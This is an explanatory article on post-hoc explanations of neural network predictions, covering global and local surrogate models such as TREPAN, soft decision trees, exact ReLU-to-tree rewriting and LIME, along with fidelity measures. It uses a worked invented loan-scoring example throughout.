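# Surrogate models, importance scores and embedding plots as explanations of deep learning predictions

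## Explaining a network's prediction after training: the basic terms

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into a prediction through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training on examples sets the numbers that govern those steps, and the trained network outputs a prediction without an explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's predictions produced after training, without changing the model. It can be a surrogate (a simpler model that imitates the network), an importance score (a number assigned to one feature of the input) or an embedding plot (a picture of the vectors inside the network). All of these can be accurate and still leave the network's actual calculation unknown, so it is important to be exact about what each one shows.

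### What a network computes

The input reaches the network as a list of numbers, x, one for each feature: the brightness of a pixel, say, or an applicant's income. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, the first layer computes

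h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁),

where W₁ is the table of weights, b₁ the list of constants and σ the nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, one for each of its units, or neurons. The second layer does the same with h₁ as its input, and so on. The last layer combines the final activations into an output score, and a threshold can turn that score into a decision. The nonlinear function matters a good deal here. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and no feature's effect could depend on the value of another.

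Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write training as a search for the parameters θ (all the weights and constants together) that make the average error over n training examples as small as possible:

θ* = arg min (1/n) Σ S(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct answer for example i and S measures the error. For a deep network nobody can solve this exactly. The usual method, gradient descent, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers choose the layer sizes and the error measure, but no one chooses an individual weight or gives it a meaning.

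### Why the weights do not supply a reason

Anyone who has a network's weights can repeat its calculation exactly, but the prediction is still hard to explain, partly because of the network's size. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. This is tiny by current standards, yet the links between those two layers alone carry 512 weights. Someone working through the calculation by hand would get the network's prediction, along with dozens of intermediate values that have no names. Burkart and Huber describe parameters such as weights as often "abstract and disconnected from the real world".

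Examining single neurons is of limited help in explaining a prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people would see as unrelated. One proposed cause is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. The survey treats this as a hypothesis, since the same mixing can arise when there are enough neurons for every concept.

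*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) provides some direct evidence about single weights. The researchers took small language models, set one weight at a time to zero, and recorded where in a text the model's next-word predictions changed. A separate language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, and the weight passed only if the rule held up reliably across ten further stretches of text. In two ordinary models, 0.4% and 1.5% of the sampled nonzero weights passed, compared with 9.6% and 15% in two models whose training forces nearly all weights to zero. The automated procedure may have missed valid descriptions of weights that failed, so the low figures don't prove that those weights are meaningless. For a weight that passed, the rule describes only when the weight matters, not what it contributes.

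A white-box model, by contrast, is one whose whole calculation a person can read. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggests testing this by whether a person could work through every step from the input and the model's parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list decision trees, rules and linear models as the kinds that researchers generally accept as readable. But Lipton points out that a deep tree or a linear model with many terms may be harder to follow than a compact network. For this reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its decision trees.

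### An invented loan scorer

A very small example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a lender uses a scorer with three yes/no inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: A (steady income), B (low debt) and C (long at the same address). The score is

f = 0.1 + 0.3A + 0.5AB,

and a score of 0.5 or more means approval. A and B are independent, and each is true for half of the applicants. Among real applicants C always equals A, since in this invented town the people with steady incomes are exactly the people who stay put. But C does not appear in the formula, and the scorer never reads it. Four kinds of applicant exist, in equal numbers.

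| A: steady income | B: low debt | C: long at address | Score f | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approve |

The prediction to explain is the one in the last row: an applicant with A = B = C = 1, who scores 0.9.

A network could produce these scores with two hidden units. The first passes A along unchanged. The second computes ReLU(A + B − 1), which equals 1 when A and B are both true and 0 otherwise. The output is 0.1 plus 0.3 times the first activation plus 0.5 times the second. Nobody has a formula like this for a real network, but in this toy example a reader can check any explanation of the score against the true calculation.

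### Global and local, perturbation, embedding

A global explanation covers all inputs, while a local one covers a single prediction and the inputs near it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes the contrast as one between individual outputs and the behaviour of the model as a whole. The two explanations can differ without either being wrong. Low debt matters a great deal to the loan scorer globally, because no one gets approval without it, but it makes no difference for an applicant with no steady income, whose score is 0.1 either way. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the widely used local method LIME, makes the general point that features can matter globally and not locally, or the reverse. Simple explanations are also easier to find locally, since a surrogate that covers fewer inputs gives up less of its match to the original model to stay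 simple, as Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues show in *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021).

Many post-hoc methods use perturbation, which means they alter an input, feed it to the network and record how the output changes. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) describes this as a way to outline a model's behaviour around one decision. For the applicant who scores 0.9, changing only B from 1 to 0 lowers the score to 0.4, while changing only C leaves it at 0.9.

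The second perturbation creates an applicant who has a steady income and has not lived long at their address, and no real applicant fits that description. Changing A alone also creates an applicant unlike any real one. These inputs are off-distribution, meaning that they are unlike any in the network's training data or any it will receive in use. The network still returns a score for them, but its training gives no reason to expect that score to be sensible. Guidotti and colleagues describe an extreme case from image recognition, where researchers produced pictures that no person could recognise, such as white static, and networks labelled them as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. An explanation that relies on perturbations may therefore rest partly on behaviour that never occurs in use.

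An embedding is the vector of internal activations by which a network represents an input, usually read from one chosen layer. Computing it requires access to the network's internals, whereas surrogates and many importance scores need only its inputs and outputs. In the two-unit version of the loan scorer, the approved applicant has the embedding (1, 1) and an applicant with steady income and high debt has (1, 0). Everyone without a steady income has (0, 0), so their embeddings don't show how their debts differ. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers or more, but they can be compared in the same way. Lipton describes explaining a prediction by listing the examples whose hidden activations are closest to those of the input.

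### What each form of explanation states

The most familiar post-hoc explanation is probably the saliency map, a heat map laid over an image. In its basic form, it shows the gradient of the output score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Bright areas mark the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. The map is easy to read and quick to compute, but it is strictly local, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Barez and colleagues add that different methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the network's parameters, which is a flaw in a method meant to explain that network. Even a reliable map doesn't show how the network uses the pixels it highlights.

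Surrogates, importance scores and embedding plots also suit inputs like a loan form, where there is no image to colour and a yes/no answer cannot change "very slightly". *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), a review, lists the same broad families (simplification, feature relevance and visualisation) as the common post-hoc explanations for multi-layer networks. Each of the three gives quite different information about the approved applicant.

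- A surrogate supports the statement "the network behaves like this rule". For the loan scorer the rule might be: approve when income is steady and debt is low. Somebody obtains it by training a readable model on the network's own outputs.
- An importance score supports the statement "this feature contributed this much". The amount depends on the baseline, the reference against which the method measures the contribution. Compared with the same applicant with high debt, low debt adds 0.5 to the score. Compared with an even mix of high and low debt, it adds only 0.25, because the score under that mix averages 0.65.
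- An embedding plot supports the statement "the network represents this input as similar to those". It squeezes many embeddings into two or three dimensions, so that inputs with similar activations tend to appear near each other. Which feature made them similar is something the plot leaves open, as is whether the similarity affected the score.

### Fidelity

The surrogate's statement is the easiest of these to quantify. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. Guidotti and colleagues explain that researchers measure it much like accuracy, but use the network's output in place of the correct answer. A surrogate therefore gains fidelity by copying the network's mistakes, and researchers can compute fidelity without knowing the correct answers.

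For decisions, the usual measure is the rate of agreement:

agreement = (number of inputs on which f and g give the same decision) / (number of inputs),

where f is the network and g the surrogate. For numerical scores it is

R² = 1 − E[(f − g)²] / Var(f),

where E is the average over the chosen inputs and Var(f) is the variance of the network's scores over those same inputs. A value of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every score. A value of 0 means that it does no better than giving every input the network's average score. *When stakes are high* (2020), which builds readable substitutes for insurance models, uses the sample version of this formula and gives its range as 0 to 1. Eshbaugh notes that it has no lower limit, and a surrogate that does worse than the constant average does indeed get a negative value.

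Agreement on decisions and R² can differ widely, as the loan scorer shows. A surrogate that gives every applicant the scorer's average score, 0.375, refuses everyone. Since the scorer refuses three applicants in four, the two agree on 75% of decisions, but the surrogate's R² is 0. A better surrogate gives 0.9 when A and B are both true and 0.2 otherwise. It agrees with the scorer on every decision, but its R² is about 0.86 because it gives the same score to applicants the scorer rates 0.1 and those it rates 0.4. High agreement is thus easy to achieve when one decision is much more common than the other. Partly for that reason, other measures are useful alongside agreement. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) also reports precision (here, the share of the surrogate's approvals that the original model also approves) and recall (the share of the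 original's approvals that the surrogate also approves).

A fidelity figure also applies only to the inputs it was measured on. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. R² between the two was about 0.65 on held-out homes from that middle range, 0.289 in the lowest-income tenth and about 0.65 in the highest-income tenth. Fidelity does not always fall on unfamiliar inputs, so it has to be measured on them.

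Writers use "fidelity" in two senses. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines it as closeness to the model's predictions, which is what both formulas measure. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses it for how well an explanation aligns with the model's internal workings. The second sense is a stronger claim, that the surrogate reaches its output by the same internal steps as the network, and "mechanistic agreement" is a clearer name for it. Neither formula can establish mechanistic agreement, since both compare only the outputs f and g.

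## White-box surrogates of a whole network

To make a global surrogate, someone runs the network on a set of inputs and records the outputs. They then fit a readable model to these input-output pairs and measure its fidelity on inputs not used in the fitting. These fresh inputs are essential because a decision tree with enough leaves can memorise its whole training set.

The surrogate's training inputs can come from the network's own training data, from unlabelled examples or from a program that generates artificial ones. Labelling them with the network takes little effort, so the surrogate can have far more training examples than the network had. The labels can be the network's decisions or its full scores. Scores carry more information, because applicants who score 0.51 and 0.9 get the same label if both are approved.

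In a survey of optimisation methods, Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the fitting step as

min L(g, f) + λR(g), over all g in G,

where f is the network and G is a family of readable models, such as decision trees. L measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the network's, R measures the surrogate's size or complexity, and λ sets how much fidelity to give up for a smaller model.

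### A linear formula and a tree for the loan scorer

The choice of family can matter a great deal. For the loan scorer, the linear formula with the smallest average squared error over the four kinds of applicant is

g = −0.025 + 0.55A + 0.25B.

The scorer adds 0.5 only when A and B are both true. A linear formula cannot express that condition, so it spreads the 0.5 over the two features. Half of the applicants with a steady income also have low debt, so A's coefficient becomes 0.3 plus half of 0.5. By the same reasoning, B's becomes half of 0.5. Every score from the linear formula is 0.125 too high or too low, and R² is about 0.85.

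That looks like a good fit, and linear surrogates of real networks sometimes fit even better. Eshbaugh got an R² of about 0.92 with one for the insurance-cost network. But the formula here gives 0.525 to an applicant with a steady income and high debt, just enough for approval, while the scorer gives the same applicant 0.4, which means refusal. The surrogate therefore gets one decision in four wrong, the same error rate as the constant surrogate that refuses everyone.

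A decision tree with three leaves, by contrast, reproduces the scorer exactly. Its first node tests A. If A is false, the score is 0.1. If A is true, a second node tests B, and the score is 0.4 or 0.9 depending on the result.

| Surrogate | Leaves | R² | Same decision as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.375 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Tree that tests only A | 2 | 0.71 | 75% |
| Linear formula | none | 0.85 | 75% |
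| Tree with one test, "A and B both true" | 2 | 0.86 | 100% |
| Tree that tests A, then B | 3 | 1 | 100% |

The penalty λ determines which of these a fitting program returns. If each node may test only one feature, L is 1 − R² and R is the number of leaves, the program returns the exact tree when λ is below about 0.29. When λ is between 0.29 and 0.71, it returns the two-leaf tree, which approves everyone with a steady income. The right value of λ depends on how large a model the reader is willing to study, so it cannot be computed from the data.

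A decision tree can be much larger than an equivalent linear formula. For example, a score that adds up 20 weighted yes/no features fits on one line as a linear formula. If no two combinations of features give the same total, an exact tree that tests one feature at a time and stores a single score in each leaf would need 2²⁰ leaves, or just over a million.

An inexact tree may make errors in only some of its leaves. *ReasonX* (2026), a method for reasoning about decision trees as explanations, gives each leaf of a surrogate its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the original model makes the same prediction there. The two-leaf tree that tests only A has an overall fidelity of 75%, but the leaf for applicants without a steady income has a fidelity of 100% and the other leaf has 50%.

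### TREPAN: growing a tree by querying the network

An ordinary tree-learning program divides its training examples at every node, so it has to choose the tests for nodes near the bottom using only a handful of examples. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents TREPAN, an algorithm that gets around this shortage by using the network as an oracle, a source that will classify any input the algorithm submits.

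1. The network classifies all the training examples, and its classifications replace the true labels. The tree starts as a single leaf.
2. TREPAN picks the leaf where an extra test could raise fidelity the most. It ranks leaves by reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the estimated share of those inputs on which tree and network agree.
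3. It considers at least 1,000 inputs at that leaf. If too few training examples arrive there, it generates synthetic inputs that satisfy every test on the path from the root, and the network classifies those too.
4. It finds the single-feature test that best separates the network's classes. It then tries to improve this into an m-of-n test, which an input passes when at least m of n listed conditions hold. At each step it adds one condition and either keeps m as it is or raises it by one.
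5. The two outcomes of the test become new leaves, and TREPAN queries the network again at each. A leaf is final once TREPAN has 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there belong to one class. Otherwise the leaf joins the queue for expansion.
6. Growth stops when the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

Applied to the loan scorer's decisions, TREPAN might start with a test of A. Adding B and raising m from one to two gives the test 2-of-{A, B}, which only the approved applicants pass, so the tree is finished after one node. Without m-of-n tests, TREPAN would split on A alone and then choose a leaf to expand. The leaf for applicants without a steady income has a priority of 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0, because the scorer refuses all of them. The other leaf has a priority of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, so TREPAN would expand it next.

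TREPAN draws each feature of its synthetic inputs separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, which loses the correlations between features. Half of the applicants it generated at the root of the loan tree would have different values for A and C, although no real applicant does. These artificial applicants are somewhat useful here, because only they can show that the scorer depends on A and ignores C. But they are also off-distribution, so a tree with a limited number of nodes may use some nodes to match the network on inputs it will never receive in practice.

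Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four classification tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), recognising protein-coding DNA, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from data. They measured both accuracy and fidelity on test examples.

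| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

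The trees that TREPAN built to imitate a network were more accurate than the trees that C4.5 learned from the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. TREPAN's trees also had fewer nodes, but node counts somewhat understate their size because a single m-of-n test can list many conditions. When every condition is counted separately, TREPAN's promoter trees average 23.8 conditions and C4.5's average 11.2. TREPAN's protein-coding trees are still much smaller, averaging 36 conditions against 155 for C4.5.

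The fidelity figures are less encouraging for explaining individual predictions. On promoters, the tree and the network disagree on about one test sequence in seven, and for those sequences the tree's path explains a prediction that the network did not make. The networks were also small, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units, so these results provide little evidence about how well a 15-node tree could imitate a modern deep network.

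### Distillation into a soft decision tree

TREPAN's tests work best on features that mean something individually, such as a patient's blood pressure. A single pixel of a photograph means very little. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, therefore built trees whose nodes look at the whole image at once. Each inner node i has a learned filter wᵢ, which is a list of weights with one for every pixel, and sends the image x to its right-hand branch with probability

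pᵢ(x) = s(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)).

Here x·wᵢ is the weighted sum of the pixels, bᵢ is a constant, s is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β controls how sharp the choice is. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class. The tree is "soft" because both branches have some probability, which lets gradient descent adjust all the filters and leaves together. Frosst and Hinton had to add a penalty that pushes each node to use its two branches about equally, because training otherwise tended to stall with nodes that sent almost every input down the same branch.

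They trained the tree by distillation, which means using one model's outputs as training targets for another. The targets combined the true labels with the network's predicted probabilities. For a badly written 3, a network might assign 70% to "3" and 25% to "8". The tree can learn from these probabilities which digits are easy to confuse, which it couldn't learn from the label "3" alone.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% accuracy when it learned from the true labels alone. The distilled tree reached 96.76%, and the network 99.21%. Distillation closed about half the gap, but the distilled tree made roughly four times as many errors as the network.

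These accuracies set limits on the fidelity, though they don't measure it directly. The network's accuracy is 2.45 percentage points higher than the tree's, so the two must differ on at least 2.45% of the images. They must also agree wherever both are right, which is at least 95.97% of the images. Agreement therefore lies between about 96.0% and 97.6%. On a second dataset, which describes printed capital letters by numerical attributes, the distilled tree reached 81.0% accuracy and the group of networks that supplied its targets reached 95.9%, so they differ on at least 14.9% of the letters.

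To explain a prediction, Frosst and Hinton take the most probable leaf and list the filters on the path to it. Averaging over all the leaves would be marginally more accurate, but the explanation would then include every filter in the tree. Some filters are easy to interpret when displayed as images. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node near the bottom separates 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to the two areas where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. In a tree for the board game Connect 4, the filter at the root separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from those with pieces in the centre.

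Such a tree is hard to call readable, though. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a path through eight nodes involves more than 6,000 weights. Each node computes a weighted sum and passes it through a nonlinear function, as a single neuron does. Nobody could work through this by hand in reasonable time, so the tree fails Lipton's test for a readable model. The reader has to interpret a sequence of pictures instead, and the filters near the root are likely to be the hardest because they separate whole groups of digits at once. The filters for the letter data can't be viewed as pictures, because the inputs are not images.

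Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to be used in place of the network, in which case the path through the tree describes the actual calculation behind each prediction. They write that the tree imitates the network's outputs but "works in a completely different way", so it is weaker as an explanation of the original network.

### Rewriting a ReLU network exactly as a tree

Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate empirical if it needs to match the original model only on a finite set of inputs. They list TREPAN and Frosst and Hinton's distillation among the classic examples. They point out that newer solvers, which can find the best possible small tree for a dataset, would work equally well on a network's labels. Using these solvers would remove the errors that come from choosing tests one at a time, as TREPAN does, but not those that come from the tree being too small. Other methods allow a tree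 of any size and require it to reproduce the network without error.

An exact tree exists because a ReLU unit is either on, passing its weighted sum along, or off, with an output of zero. In a network with two hidden layers, fixing the state of every unit turns the whole calculation into

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where D₁ and D₂ are tables with a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For fixed D₁ and D₂ this is a linear formula in x. A tree can therefore use one level for each hidden unit. Each node tests whether that unit's sum is positive, and each leaf holds the linear formula for one pattern of states. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, described such a conversion for fully connected and convolutional networks, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) contains a proof that every feedforward ReLU network has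 a tree that matches it on all inputs. Engineers can do the same for networks that steer machines, as *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) shows.

The two-unit version of the loan scorer makes a manageable example. Its first unit is on when A > 0 and its second when A + B − 1 > 0. With both off, the output is 0.1. With only the first on, it is 0.1 + 0.3A. With both on, it is

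0.1 + 0.3A + 0.5(A + B − 1) = −0.4 + 0.8A + 0.5B,

which gives 0.9 for the approved applicant. The fourth pattern, with only the second unit on, cannot occur for yes/no inputs. The exact tree therefore has three leaves, like the readable tree above, but its second test involves A and B together.

With n hidden units there can be as many as 2ⁿ patterns. A ReLU network the size of the one Eshbaugh used for insurance costs has 48 hidden units and up to 2⁴⁸ patterns, or about 280 trillion. Many may be impossible, but even a tiny fraction would be too many to read. Each node may also test a weighted sum of all the features. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) introduces a type of network in which M neurons can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so a small network can store a very large tree.

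Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, made the conversion much faster by building only the branches that inputs in a given dataset reach. In their tests, the tree's outputs matched the network's to within the computer's numerical precision. They extrapolate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while an earlier algorithm would need around 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. Most of the networks they explained had 12 hidden neurons, and the largest had 96.

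However, a new input may switch the network's units into a pattern that no example in the dataset produced. The pruned tree then has no branch for that pattern, and someone has to go back to the original network to add one. The tree is therefore exact only for inputs whose patterns it already contains.

Monke and colleagues call the trees "too complex to understand" even after pruning, and summarise them with importance scores. A decision tree can therefore match a network perfectly and still not be a white-box model. However, some of the networks they converted used a single linear formula for all the data, and the exact rewriting showed that these networks were much simpler than their architecture suggested.

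### Small surrogates with a proof of equivalence

Ideally a surrogate would be small enough to read and come with a proof that it matches the network everywhere. Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate faithful if it reproduces the original model exactly, over all inputs or a stated part of them. The clearest results concern tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the smallest single tree that behaves identically to a given ensemble. It works through the regions into which the ensemble's tests divide the input space.

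In general, though, this problem is very hard. A program can quickly check whether two single trees are equivalent by comparing their leaves. Checking whether one tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The same difficulty applies to ReLU networks. On yes/no features, a ReLU network can copy an ensemble by using one hidden unit for each leaf, just as the loan scorer's second unit detects that A and B are both true. A fast equivalence test for all ReLU networks would therefore also be a fast test for these ensembles. Modern solvers can often handle NP-hard problems of moderate size, but a small exact tree may not exist.

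Access to the network's internals may help with the search. According to *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024), learning a decision tree from queries alone is hard, but an algorithm that also uses the network's internal structure can find a suitable tree in polynomial time. This guarantee holds only if the network's activations already encode the partial paths of such a tree in a simple linear form. TREPAN could not exploit this encoding because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

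Other guarantees are narrower. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) studies model extraction, in which an outsider reconstructs a hidden model from its responses. Its method can certify that a copy of a tree ensemble is exact. The copy of a large ensemble is sometimes a smaller, single tree, because many of the original trees were redundant. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) cites earlier algorithms with performance guarantees for surrogate trees under the uniform distribution, in which every combination of feature values is equally likely. For the loan scorer, this would give equal weight to eight combinations of A, B and C, including four that no applicant has.

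Requiring less than full equivalence is often more practical. Vidal and Ferry describe a hybrid model in which readable rules handle some inputs and the original model handles the rest. For the loan scorer, the rule "no steady income, score 0.1" covers half of the applicants without error, and the other half need no approximation because the original model scores them. Another option is to require equivalence only for plausible inputs, or only within one region of the input space. A smaller region usually needs a smaller tree, but the tree then explains only the predictions for inputs in that region.

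## White-box surrogates around a single prediction

A local surrogate only has to match the network near one input, so it can be very small, such as a weighted sum of six words, even when no readable model could match the network on all inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works for any model, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

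### How LIME builds a surrogate

1. LIME recodes the input as a list of yes/no components that a person can understand. For a text, each component is a word that is present or absent. For a photo, it is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels that is visible or hidden. For a table, the software divides each numerical column into bins, and a component is 1 if the value lies in the same bin as the original value. The original input is therefore a list of ones.
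2. It creates perturbations by setting random components to 0.
3. It turns each perturbation back into a real input, by deleting words, greying out patches or drawing a value from another bin, and records the network's score for it.
4. It gives each perturbation a weight π, which is larger the closer the perturbation is to the original input.
5. It fits a short linear formula to the scores, so that perturbations with large weights count most. The coefficients are the explanation.

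In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that achieves

min L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), over all g in G,

which is the objective for a global surrogate with the weights π added and the complexity penalty written as Ω. For linear surrogates, L is the weighted squared error

L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z is a perturbed input and z′ its yes/no recoding. LIME sets Ω to zero for formulas with at most K components and to infinity for longer ones, so K is a strict limit. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long. LIME instead selects them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then computes their coefficients by least squares.

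With 5,000 perturbations, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image classification network, took about ten minutes.

The recoding limits what LIME can find. If a network labels sepia-toned photos as "retro", hiding patches will not reveal this, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. When the recoding is suitable, LIME can recover the right features. The researchers tested this on product reviews, using simple classifiers that relied on at most ten words per review, and the explanations included more than 90% of those words on average. Explanations of a deep network can't be checked this way, because there is no list of the features it relied on.

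### The husky and wolf study

To test whether explanations expose a flawed model, the researchers deliberately trained one. They chose 20 training photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

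Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature.

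| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of it may come from seeing the photos a second time, since the study had no comparison group that looked twice without explanations. The flaw was also unusually easy to display because snow covers visible patches of the picture. The study is good evidence that LIME can expose this kind of flaw, but much weaker evidence that it can expose subtler ones.

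### How local is "local"?

LIME's perturbations can be very different from the original input, and only the weights make the surrogate local. In the loan scorer example, LIME recodes the approved applicant as A = B = C = 1. Suppose it draws all eight combinations of the three features equally often and multiplies a perturbation's weight by w for each removed feature, so that an applicant missing one feature has weight w and one missing all three has weight w³.

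The weighted fit then treats each feature as present with probability p = 1/(1 + w), independently of the others. With many perturbations, the surrogate is

g = 0.1 − 0.5p² + (0.3 + 0.5p)A + 0.5pB.

The scorer adds 0.5 for a steady income only when debt is also low, as it is in a share p of the weighted perturbations. A's coefficient is therefore 0.3 + 0.5p, and B's is 0.5p for the same reason.

| Weight w per removed feature | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Surrogate's score for the applicant (true score 0.9) |
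|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| approaching 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The scorer and the applicant are the same in every row, yet low debt appears twice as important in the last row as in the first. At w = 1, the surrogate is the global linear formula for the scorer. As w approaches 0, it becomes −0.4 + 0.8A + 0.5B, the formula in the approved applicants' leaf of the exact tree for the two-unit network. A user can get either formula, or anything between them, by changing w.

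Both sets of coefficients are valid. As w approaches 0, each coefficient measures how far the score would fall if that feature alone changed. At w = 1, each measures the feature's average effect when the others are present half the time. But LIME displays the coefficients without indicating which effect they measure. In the last row they add up to 1.3, more than the applicant's whole score, because each includes the full 0.5 that depends on both features. The intercept of −0.4 corrects for this, but a chart of the coefficients leaves it out.

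C correctly gets a coefficient of zero, but only because LIME, like TREPAN, also queries the model on off-distribution applicants. With real applicants alone, the fit could split A's coefficient between A and C in any way.

### The default neighbourhood is wide

In the standard software for tables, w = exp(−1/(2ν²)), where ν is a setting called the bandwidth. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give its default as √(0.75d) for d features. For the loan scorer, this makes w about 0.80 and the coefficients about 0.58 and 0.28, close to the global ones. A perturbation that differs from the original in every feature still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, regardless of the number of features. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that when the default bandwidth is large, it has nearly the same effect as giving every perturbation a weight of 1.

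The situation is similar for images. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a default kernel width of 0.25, combined with the cosine distance. With these settings, hiding one patch of an 11-patch photo gives a weight of about 0.98, and hiding half of a photo's patches gives about 0.50.

A much smaller bandwidth is not a simple remedy. The last row of the loan table assumes plain least squares, but the standard software also adds a small penalty for large coefficients. If w is tiny, the perturbations carry so little weight that this penalty dominates and all the coefficients shrink towards zero.

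### What the coefficients converge to

With enough perturbations, LIME's coefficients for tabular data settle at values that a formula can predict. Garreau and von Luxburg derived this formula for the default method without the small penalty. When the bandwidth is very large, it simplifies to

βⱼ = k/(k − 1) × (E[f | feature j in the original bin] − E[f]),

where k is the number of bins per feature and E is the average over all perturbations. For low debt in the loan scorer, k is 2, the average score with low debt is 0.5 and the overall average is 0.375. The formula gives 2 × 0.125 = 0.25, as in the first row of the table.

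Some of the consequences are reassuring. A feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. If the model is linear, each of the surrogate's coefficients is proportional to the model's own coefficient for that feature.

However, the factor of proportionality can be zero. For a linear model, the factor is the feature's average value in the input's own bin minus the mean of its averages in the other bins. For example, a feature might be spread evenly between −10 and 10, with a value of 1 for the input being explained. With four bins, the input's bin averages 2.5 and the others average −0.83, so the factor is 3.33. With five bins, the input falls in the middle bin and both averages are 0, so the coefficient is 0 however strongly the model depends on the feature. In an experiment by Garreau and von Luxburg with ten features, changing from four bins to five moved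 all ten coefficients close to zero.

Because of binning, LIME also gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to any two inputs that fall in the same bin for every feature. If a small change moves an input across a bin boundary, its explanation can change completely.

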